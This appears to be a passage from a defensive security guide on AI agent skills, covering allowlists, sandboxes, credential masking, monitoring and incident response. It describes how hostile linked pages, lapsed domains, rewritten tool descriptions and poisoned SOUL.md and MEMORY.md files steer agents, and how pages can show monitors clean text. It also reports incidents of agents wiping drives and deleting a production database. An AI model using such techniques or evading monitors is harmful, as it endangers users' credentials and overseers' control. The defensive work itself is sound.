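Suppose the form-filling skill needs a library from npm and a setup page from a software vendor called Acme. The developer wants to block everything else and can permit the setup page in three ways.

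An allowlist can permit everything on Acme's site with a domain rule, or only the setup page with a path rule. GitHub supports both in the firewall for its Copilot cloud agent, where a domain rule also covers every subdomain and a path rule also covers anything below the named path. Alternatively, the developer's team can review the page, save a copy on a server it controls and change the skill's link to point there, which keeps Acme's site off the allowlist.

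| | Lookalike domain | Lapsed domain | Compromised vendor site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain | Blocked, if the list has Acme's real address | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| One path | Blocked, if the list has Acme's real address | Not blocked | Blocked only if the intruder can't change that page |
| Internal copy | Later changes blocked | Later changes blocked | Later changes blocked |

An allowlist blocks lookalike domains only if the developer finds Acme's address independently, for example from an existing contract or invoice. A lookalike address can get onto the list if the developer copies addresses from the skill, or clicks "yes" when the agent asks about an unfamiliar host during setup.

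Wildcards can also let in a lookalike domain. In Claude Code, a fetch rule that ends in a wildcard can match the same name under a different ending, such as .org instead of .com, and someone else may own that domain. A rule that spells out the full domain is safer.

A path rule doesn't help with a lapsed domain, because the new owner can put a page at the same path. On a compromised site, it limits which pages an intruder could use, but the intruder would probably choose the setup page anyway, since agents already follow it.

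The internal copy works even if the address misleads the reviewer. A team that copied the page behind AIR's link during review would have kept Google's genuine text, and AIR's later change would never have reached the team's agents. Like pinning, the copy doesn't help if the reviewer misses hostile content already on the page. The team also has to keep the agent and anyone outside the team from editing the copy, and can hash it to detect changes.

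The agent's network rules can block an internal copy of the page. Codex's proxy blocks names that resolve to private network addresses, even if they are on the allowlist, so the developer has to permit the exact address or loosen the setting. Claude Code's sandbox allows listed internal names that resolve to addresses in the usual private ranges. Bundling the page with the skill avoids this problem.

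The allowlist's npm entry permits every package on npm. The allowlist would still have helped against PhantomRaven, whose packages were on npm but fetched their harmful code from the attacker's server. It wouldn't have stopped the malicious version of postmark-mcp, which was on npm, so the developer needs the lockfile as well as the network rule.

### When many people share one host

A domain rule relies on one trusted party controlling the domain's content, but almost anyone can open an account and publish on GitHub, npm and public cloud storage.

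GitHub is also hard to leave off an allowlist. Code-hosting URLs are the most common kind in the skills PromptArmor surveyed, and some of those skills fetched malicious payloads from public GitHub repositories. An allowlist that permitted all of GitHub would have let those payloads through.

A path rule could limit the agent to one trusted repository. Copilot's firewall supports path rules, but the rules for Claude Code's fetch tool and Codex's commands match only the hostname. Users of those two tools have to allow all of GitHub, add a proxy that inspects full URLs, or keep an internal copy of the file.

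Ready-made lists are broad for the same reason. Copilot's recommended list, which is on by default, includes registries for about a dozen programming languages, public container registries and the download sites for common operating systems. When Codex's cloud version gained internet access in 2025, Willison counted 71 domains in its preset for common dependencies and warned that any of them might offer a way to send data out. Data has left through approved hosts before, as when postmark-mcp sent its extra copies through the email service it was built to use.

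Users can narrow these presets. GitHub's *Network Permissions*, which covers automated agent workflows, describes groups of hosts for each programming language, so a JavaScript project can permit the JavaScript group and leave out Python's. A workflow can also block individual hosts within a permitted group. Narrowing the presets gives the agent fewer places to find hostile content, but it doesn't separate good packages from bad ones on the same registry.

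### Limiting what a hostile instruction can do

Since a listed source can turn hostile, the agent should have no more access than its task requires. Security engineers call this least privilege.

Sandboxing greatly limits an attack that might otherwise reach the whole computer, but a misled agent could still damage the project's files or misuse an account that the user has connected. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* therefore overstates the protection when it claims that sandboxing fully isolates even a successful prompt injection. Anthropic's own documentation now says that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary", and the sandbox doesn't cover the agent's other tools.

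Credentials need the most attention, because an attacker can keep using a stolen password or access token after the agent stops. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can read most of the computer by default, including files that contain credentials. No built-in list protects those files, so the user has to name each one to protect it.

Claude Code can also mask a credential instead of blocking access to it. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved hosts, so a hostile script that copied the credential would get the placeholder. Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On a Mac, the sandbox blocks credential files instead of masking them.

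The cloud version of Codex removes configured secrets before the agent starts work. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that stop an agent on a user's computer from accessing chosen files, such as those that hold a project's passwords. Separate accounts also help. For example, if the form-filling agent's account can read only the folder with the forms, a hostile page can't make it read the payroll records.

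Read-only access also limits damage. Codex has a built-in profile that lets local commands inspect a project but not change it. That suits a skill that reviews code, like Vercel's, but not one that installs software. Even when commands can write to a project, both agents' sandboxes protect certain folders that control the agent, including Claude Code's skills folder and Codex's configuration folder. In Claude Code, this would stop a sandboxed command from rewriting a project skill, so a skill couldn't change itself between tasks that way.

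A person can also confirm each installation or command before it runs. The confirmation prompt is more useful if it names the download site, because otherwise a request like AIR's looks like a normal setup step.

For tool servers, Codex always asks the user before making a call that the tool's annotations mark as destructive, but a hostile operator controls those annotations and could mislabel a call. Codex can also send approval requests to a second agent, which checks for problems such as data theft or credential searches. The user then sees fewer prompts, but the second agent is also a language model and can make mistakes.

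### Do tight lists stop agents from being useful?

Tight restrictions break some tools, but the available evidence doesn't show how often. Anthropic lists many failures in its troubleshooting advice for Claude Code's sandbox. Docker, which runs programs in containers, doesn't work inside it. Most database drivers can't connect even to a permitted host, because they don't use the proxy. On a Mac, some command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail.

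Most of these failures come from how the sandbox works, so a longer list of hosts wouldn't fix them. The list itself causes a simpler problem when a tool needs a host that nobody has approved. The user can approve the host when asked, but if an administrator has locked the list, the task may have to wait.

In its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits the destinations it expects the agent to need, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It says this lets Codex complete common workflows without broad network access. OpenAI is describing its own product and gives no failure rate, but its account suggests that a company can use an allowlist in daily work if someone is available to approve exceptions.

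An allowlist that breaks developers' tools can also weaken security. A developer who needs Docker may tell Claude Code to run every Docker command outside the sandbox, where those commands have the developer's full access. Someone tired of prompts may turn the restrictions off. A slightly longer list that people keep using can therefore protect them better than a very short one they bypass.

How much an allowlist hinders an agent depends on the task. The form-filling skill needs two hosts, so a short list hardly hinders it. An agent that researches unfamiliar subjects can't work from a short list, because nobody knows in advance which sites it will need. Its user can still run it in a separate environment, without credentials or private files, so that an attacker can steal little through a hostile page.

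## What can monitoring catch, and how is a live channel shut?

Monitoring can catch a hostile change to a page that agents have to read live, but usually only after some agents have read it. The damage depends on how long it takes to notice the change and then to cut off every installed copy of the package. In many organisations, cutting off the copies probably takes longer than noticing the change.

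### What a defender can watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a linked page | Any edit since the last check | An edit that the owner reverses before the next check, or a page that differs for monitors and agents |
| Tool definitions | A rewritten description | New code behind the same description |
| The linked domain's registration | A lapsed or transferred domain | A break-in, or an owner who was dishonest from the start |
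| The agent's commands and network traffic | A download, an unfamiliar host or a read of a password file | Harm that looks like ordinary work, or that happens on a remote server |
| Fetched text matched with later actions | What the agent had read before it ran a command | Which sentence, if any, caused the command |

A page monitor downloads each linked page on a schedule and compares it with the last approved copy. The page's owner can defeat it by serving clean text to the monitor and different text to live agents, as the security company Mend.io describes in *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*. Downloading more often doesn't solve this. The defender has to hash the text the agent itself receives, either in the harness or at a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

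A domain monitor would have caught strangers taking over the expired domains behind some of the links in AIR's SkillJacking research. It would have found nothing in the landing-page test, because AIR changed a page on a domain it already owned.

Tool definitions are easier to watch because they arrive in a standard form. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* recommends a gateway between clients and servers that hashes each definition and raises an alert when one changes. Most alerts will come from legitimate updates, so the article suggests sending a change to a re-approval queue if the server's version number has also changed, and treating it as urgent if the number is the same.

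That would reduce false alarms, but a hostile operator can raise the version number too. The gateway should withhold the new definition until someone approves it, whichever queue it enters. A server running as a program on a developer's laptop may never send its traffic through the gateway. trackr.live acknowledges this gap and reports no test results for its method.

Network traffic can at least show which servers people use. According to tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, the network company Cloudflare can now identify MCP requests, partly from headers introduced in the July 2026 specification, and list the hosts and users involved. This helps a company find unapproved servers, but a hostile reply from an approved server travels over the same connection as a harmless one, so the list would not reveal it.

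Watching commands is worthwhile even if no package ever turns hostile. The security company Adversa AI catalogued nine public incidents with coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026, and its *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* reports that none involved a malicious skill. Legitimate tools with too much authority caused the damage, which included wiped drives and a deleted production database.

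### Scanning the package again

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. Its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) recommends scanning installed skills repeatedly, because scanners improve. A later scan can catch malicious text that an earlier scanner missed, or a malicious update to the skill's own files. But no scan can catch a change to a linked page unless it opens the link.

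Products differ in how often they check skills. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Skill Security (Preview)* describes scanning an uploaded skill before use to produce a fingerprint and a verdict of "Allowed" or "Blocked". *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, from the security vendor Akto, claims that the company's product rechecks skills about every six hours, and tool definitions each time it observes a list of tools. Akto also rates any skill that pulls content from a web address at runtime as high-risk, whatever the page currently contains. This avoids the problem of a page changing after it is scanned, but it causes many false alarms. Akto doesn't report how often its rechecks have caught an attack.

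### How many runs happen before the first check?

Suppose 1,000 people have installed the form-filling skill and each uses it five times a day. Each run fetches the setup page, so agents fetch it 5,000 times a day. If the owner makes the page hostile at a random moment, the change falls on average halfway between two checks. Agents would then fetch the hostile page about 17,500 times before the next check if checks are weekly, and about 104 times if they are hourly.

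Someone then has to read the alert, decide that the change is hostile and stop the skill. If *N* is the number of installations, *k* the runs per installation per day, *T* the time between checks and *R* the response time, both in days, the average number of hostile fetches is

*N* × *k* × (*T*/2 + *R*)

The last column below assumes a response time of eight hours, which adds 1,667 runs.

| Time between checks | Average runs before the first check | Worst case before the first check | Average with an eight-hour response |
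|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 17,500 | 35,000 | 19,167 |
| One day | 2,500 | 5,000 | 4,167 |
| Six hours | 625 | 1,250 | 2,292 |
| One hour | 104 | 208 | 1,771 |

Checking daily instead of weekly saves 15,000 runs. Checking constantly instead of hourly saves only 104 more, while cutting the response time from eight hours to four saves 833. A team that already checks hourly should therefore focus on responding faster.

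The number of machines reached matters more than the number of runs, because one successful run can be enough to steal a password. If each person's five daily runs are evenly spaced, each machine fetches the page every 4.8 hours. An eight-hour response therefore lets the hostile page reach all 1,000 machines, whether checks are hourly or weekly. Hourly checks with a one-hour response reduce that to about 310 machines on average.

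These figures assume that every installation is active, that people use the skill evenly through the day and night, and that the first check after the change identifies it as hostile. They count all fetches, including those by agents that will refuse the instruction. An attacker who knows the schedule can produce the worst case by changing the page just after a check.

A check can also miss the change. If each check independently detects it with probability *d*, the average delay before detection is *T*(1/*d* − 1/2). At *d* = 0.5, the delay is one and a half intervals, compared with half an interval if every check worked. With hourly checks, that means about 313 runs before detection instead of 104. If the server always shows the monitor a clean page, *d* is zero and the monitor never detects the change.

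A client can avoid the delay by comparing the page with an approved hash on every load, as pinning does. Version 1.0 of OWASP's list recommends this, according to Adversa AI, which helped review the list. The client should also treat a missing page, or a redirect to an unreviewed one, as a failed check. Periodic monitoring is for pages that a team can't pin because the text has to change.

### Why logs show the action but not the instruction

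An ordinary security log might show that an agent downloaded a program at 14:02 and ran it. The instruction that prompted the download was in the model's context window, and the harness may not have saved it in any log that security staff can read. Even if the log contains the address of the page the instruction came from, the page may have changed by the time an investigator opens it.

MCP clients have the same problem. According to trackr.live, common clients don't record the full list of tool descriptions where a company's monitoring system can read it. Noma similarly complained that skills leave little trace of why an agent acted.

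OWASP's June draft recommends logging every file access, network call, shell command and memory write. This is good advice as far as it goes, but all four are actions. An investigator also needs the text that came before them. For the form-filling skill, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The setup page's full address, including any redirect |
| Text | A saved copy of what the model received, with its SHA-256 hash |
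| Time | 14:02:10 |
| Package | The form-filling skill, its version and the hash of its files |
| Model | The name and version of the model that read the page |
| Tool calls that followed | 14:02:31, downloaded a helper program; 14:02:40, ran it |

The hash lets the team find every machine that received the same hostile text. Without it, they would have to treat all 1,000 installations as exposed. The hash also saves storage, because the system can keep one copy of each version of the page, however many agents read it. The record should include the model's name because another model might have refused the same instruction.

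This record shows the order of events but doesn't prove what caused the download. The agent may have read five pages beforehand, or the user may have asked for the program. Investigators can repeat the task in a sandbox with and without the suspect page, though the model may not respond the same way each time. The connection is harder to find if the page had the agent save an instruction to its memory on Monday and the agent acted on it on Friday, so the record also has to cover memory files as a source of text.

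Saved hostile text can still be dangerous if an agent reads it. In February 2026, OpenClaw fixed a flaw that let attackers write into an agent's log files, according to OWASP (2026). The agent read those logs when troubleshooting, so the planted text could influence what it did next. A company should therefore keep its archive of fetched pages where agents can't read it. It should also strictly limit which people can access the archive, because fetched pages and commands can contain private data.

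### Shutting the channel, in order

Once a team suspects that a page has turned hostile, it should act in this order:

1. Block the source for every agent. A rule at a shared proxy can do this within minutes, whereas messages asking staff to stop using the skill may take days to work. If the page is on a shared host such as GitHub, the team may have to block the whole host for a while.
2. Disable the package on every machine and close any open sessions that used it. A model can still have the hostile text in its context after the block takes effect. Disabling the package is better than deleting it, because investigators will want its files.
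3. Preserve the fetched text. The best copy is the one an agent received. An investigator who downloads the page later may get a harmless version, so saved session transcripts can be the only evidence.
4. Replace exposed credentials. This means revoking the old ones at the service that issued them, since deleting a file from the laptop does nothing to a copy the attacker already has.
5. Look for changes that outlast the package, especially in the agent's memory and settings.

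The order is somewhat flexible. If nobody has a saved copy of the page, one person can download it from a separate computer while another sets up the block. But replacing credentials before disabling the package is a mistake, because the agent could send out the new ones too.

The team should replace every credential that the agent could read, unless its logs reliably show which ones left the machine. It should replace publishing credentials first, because a thief can use them to release malicious packages under the victim's name. In the skills.sh campaign, the attackers' targets included credentials for publishing software packages, according to TechRadar. Li and colleagues report that the campaign also collected credentials from machines that automatically build and test software, so checking only staff laptops would miss some of the damage.

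The last step, and the easiest to skip, is checking whether the skill left anything behind. OpenClaw keeps standing instructions in a file called SOUL.md and notes from earlier sessions in MEMORY.md. OWASP reports that skills in the ClawHavoc campaign wrote malicious instructions into both, so an agent could keep following them after the user had deleted the skill. The team should compare these files with clean backups and check for new scheduled tasks, hooks, tool servers and skills. If no clean backup exists, starting again with an empty memory is safer.

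OWASP's incident checklist begins with isolating the affected agents and revoking credentials. It then covers searching for further spread, notifying the registry, updating detection rules and reviewing how the company approves installations. It doesn't list preserving the fetched text, and without that text a team may never be able to show what the agent was responding to.

### Why removal from a marketplace isn't enough

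An agent loads an installed skill from the user's own computer without checking the marketplace, so removing the listing only stops new installs. Users hit by the skills.sh campaign therefore still have to delete their copies themselves, TechRadar reports.

Other sites may also still offer the skill, since a malicious skill in one registry can reappear in others that index it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Removal can take longer than the first announcement suggests. In OWASP's timeline of ClawHavoc, the count of malicious skills grew from 341 in late January 2026 to 1,184, and some of the packages stayed up for weeks after removal began.

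If every copy of a skill reads the same page, the page's host can cut them all off at once by taking it down. This wouldn't help with copies of the Moltbook skill that save each new set of instructions to disk. Someone also has to keep control of the address afterwards, because anyone else who claimed it would control the channel.

### Who can act, and what have they undertaken?

| | What they can do | What they have undertaken or done |
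|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Remove a listing, warn users, scan again | ClawHub has added automated scans and works with VirusTotal. Vercel removed the skills.sh campaign's skills within 12 hours of a report |
| Agent developer | Enforce pins, save fetched text, give administrators a way to disable packages | Anthropic screens its community marketplace but says it can't verify that plugins work as intended |
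| Employer | Block a host, disable a package on all its machines, replace credentials | Whatever its own policies require |
| User | Delete a copy, revoke personal credentials | Nothing formal |

The employer can act fastest because it can control the network, the machines and many of the accounts, but only if it knows what its staff have installed. OWASP recommends keeping an inventory of each skill's name, version, hash, installation date, installer and last scan result. It also recommends a revocation process for when someone leaves the company, since a skill they installed may still be running with their credentials.

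A scan of company laptops will miss packages that run inside an online service. Adversa AI suggests looking for them in the service's list of connected apps and in the account permissions that staff have granted.

OWASP cites a Cisco report in which only 34% of enterprises had security controls specific to AI. Someone who installed a skill on a home computer has no security team and may never hear that a marketplace has removed the skill.

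### What does NVIDIA's "verified" label cover?

NVIDIA has made more specific commitments than most publishers. In May 2026 it announced that it would catalogue its verified skills, scan them before publication, sign them, and document each with a "skill card" listing its owner, dependencies, known risks and limitations. NVIDIA's *Agent Skill Trust Pipeline* describes a further test that measures whether a skill is useful by having agents try a set of tasks in a sandbox with and without it.

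The signature covers the files in the skill's folder, so a user can check that nobody has altered them since NVIDIA signed them. It doesn't cover a page that the skill reads later. NVIDIA also calls its signing work experimental.

Which changes the check catches depends on the options people run it with. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* says strict verification should fail if someone has added unsigned files to the folder. But the example commands in NVIDIA's announcement include an option to ignore unsigned files. A user who copies those commands would probably still detect a change to a signed file but could miss a new script placed beside it.

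The scan before publication protects users less than the signature does. NVIDIA scans with its own tool, SkillSpector, which missed most of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious. The label is most useful as evidence of who made the skill and whether the files are intact.

### OWASP's list and official guidance

OWASP hasn't measured how many attacks the steps recommended in its list would stop. The June draft had no separate entry for instructions fetched at runtime. Version 1.0, published on 17 August, has one called "Untrusted External Instructions", according to Adversa AI. That version suggests putting outside documentation in the signed package as an alternative to checking a hash on every load.

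The people behind the list know the subject well, and some of them sell remedies. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* page lists Niv Hoffman as one of the project's leaders. He is AIR's chief technology officer and co-wrote its report on the landing-page test. The advice agrees with what the test showed, and his commercial interest isn't a reason to reject it. The project is still at OWASP's "Incubator" stage, and its severity scores are on hold until a related scoring system is ready at the end of 2026.

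The proposed format would help with some of the problems above. It includes a hash of the package, a list of permitted hosts and the date of the last scan, and its example manifest forbids the skill from writing to SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md. But it has no field for the hash of a page the skill fetches, so AIR's skill could have met its requirements by listing AIR's domain as a permitted host.

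Government guidance on this problem is thinner. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about the security of AI agents. OWASP describes this as the first formal US government request on the subject. Comments closed in March, and the request imposes no requirements.

Older rules may already apply, though. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers keeping an approved baseline for a system, controlling changes to it and checking its integrity. trackr.live argues that a tool's approved description belongs in that baseline, so changing it without notice would be an unauthorised change. An organisation that follows the catalogue could also add setup pages to its baseline and name a person to approve each new version.
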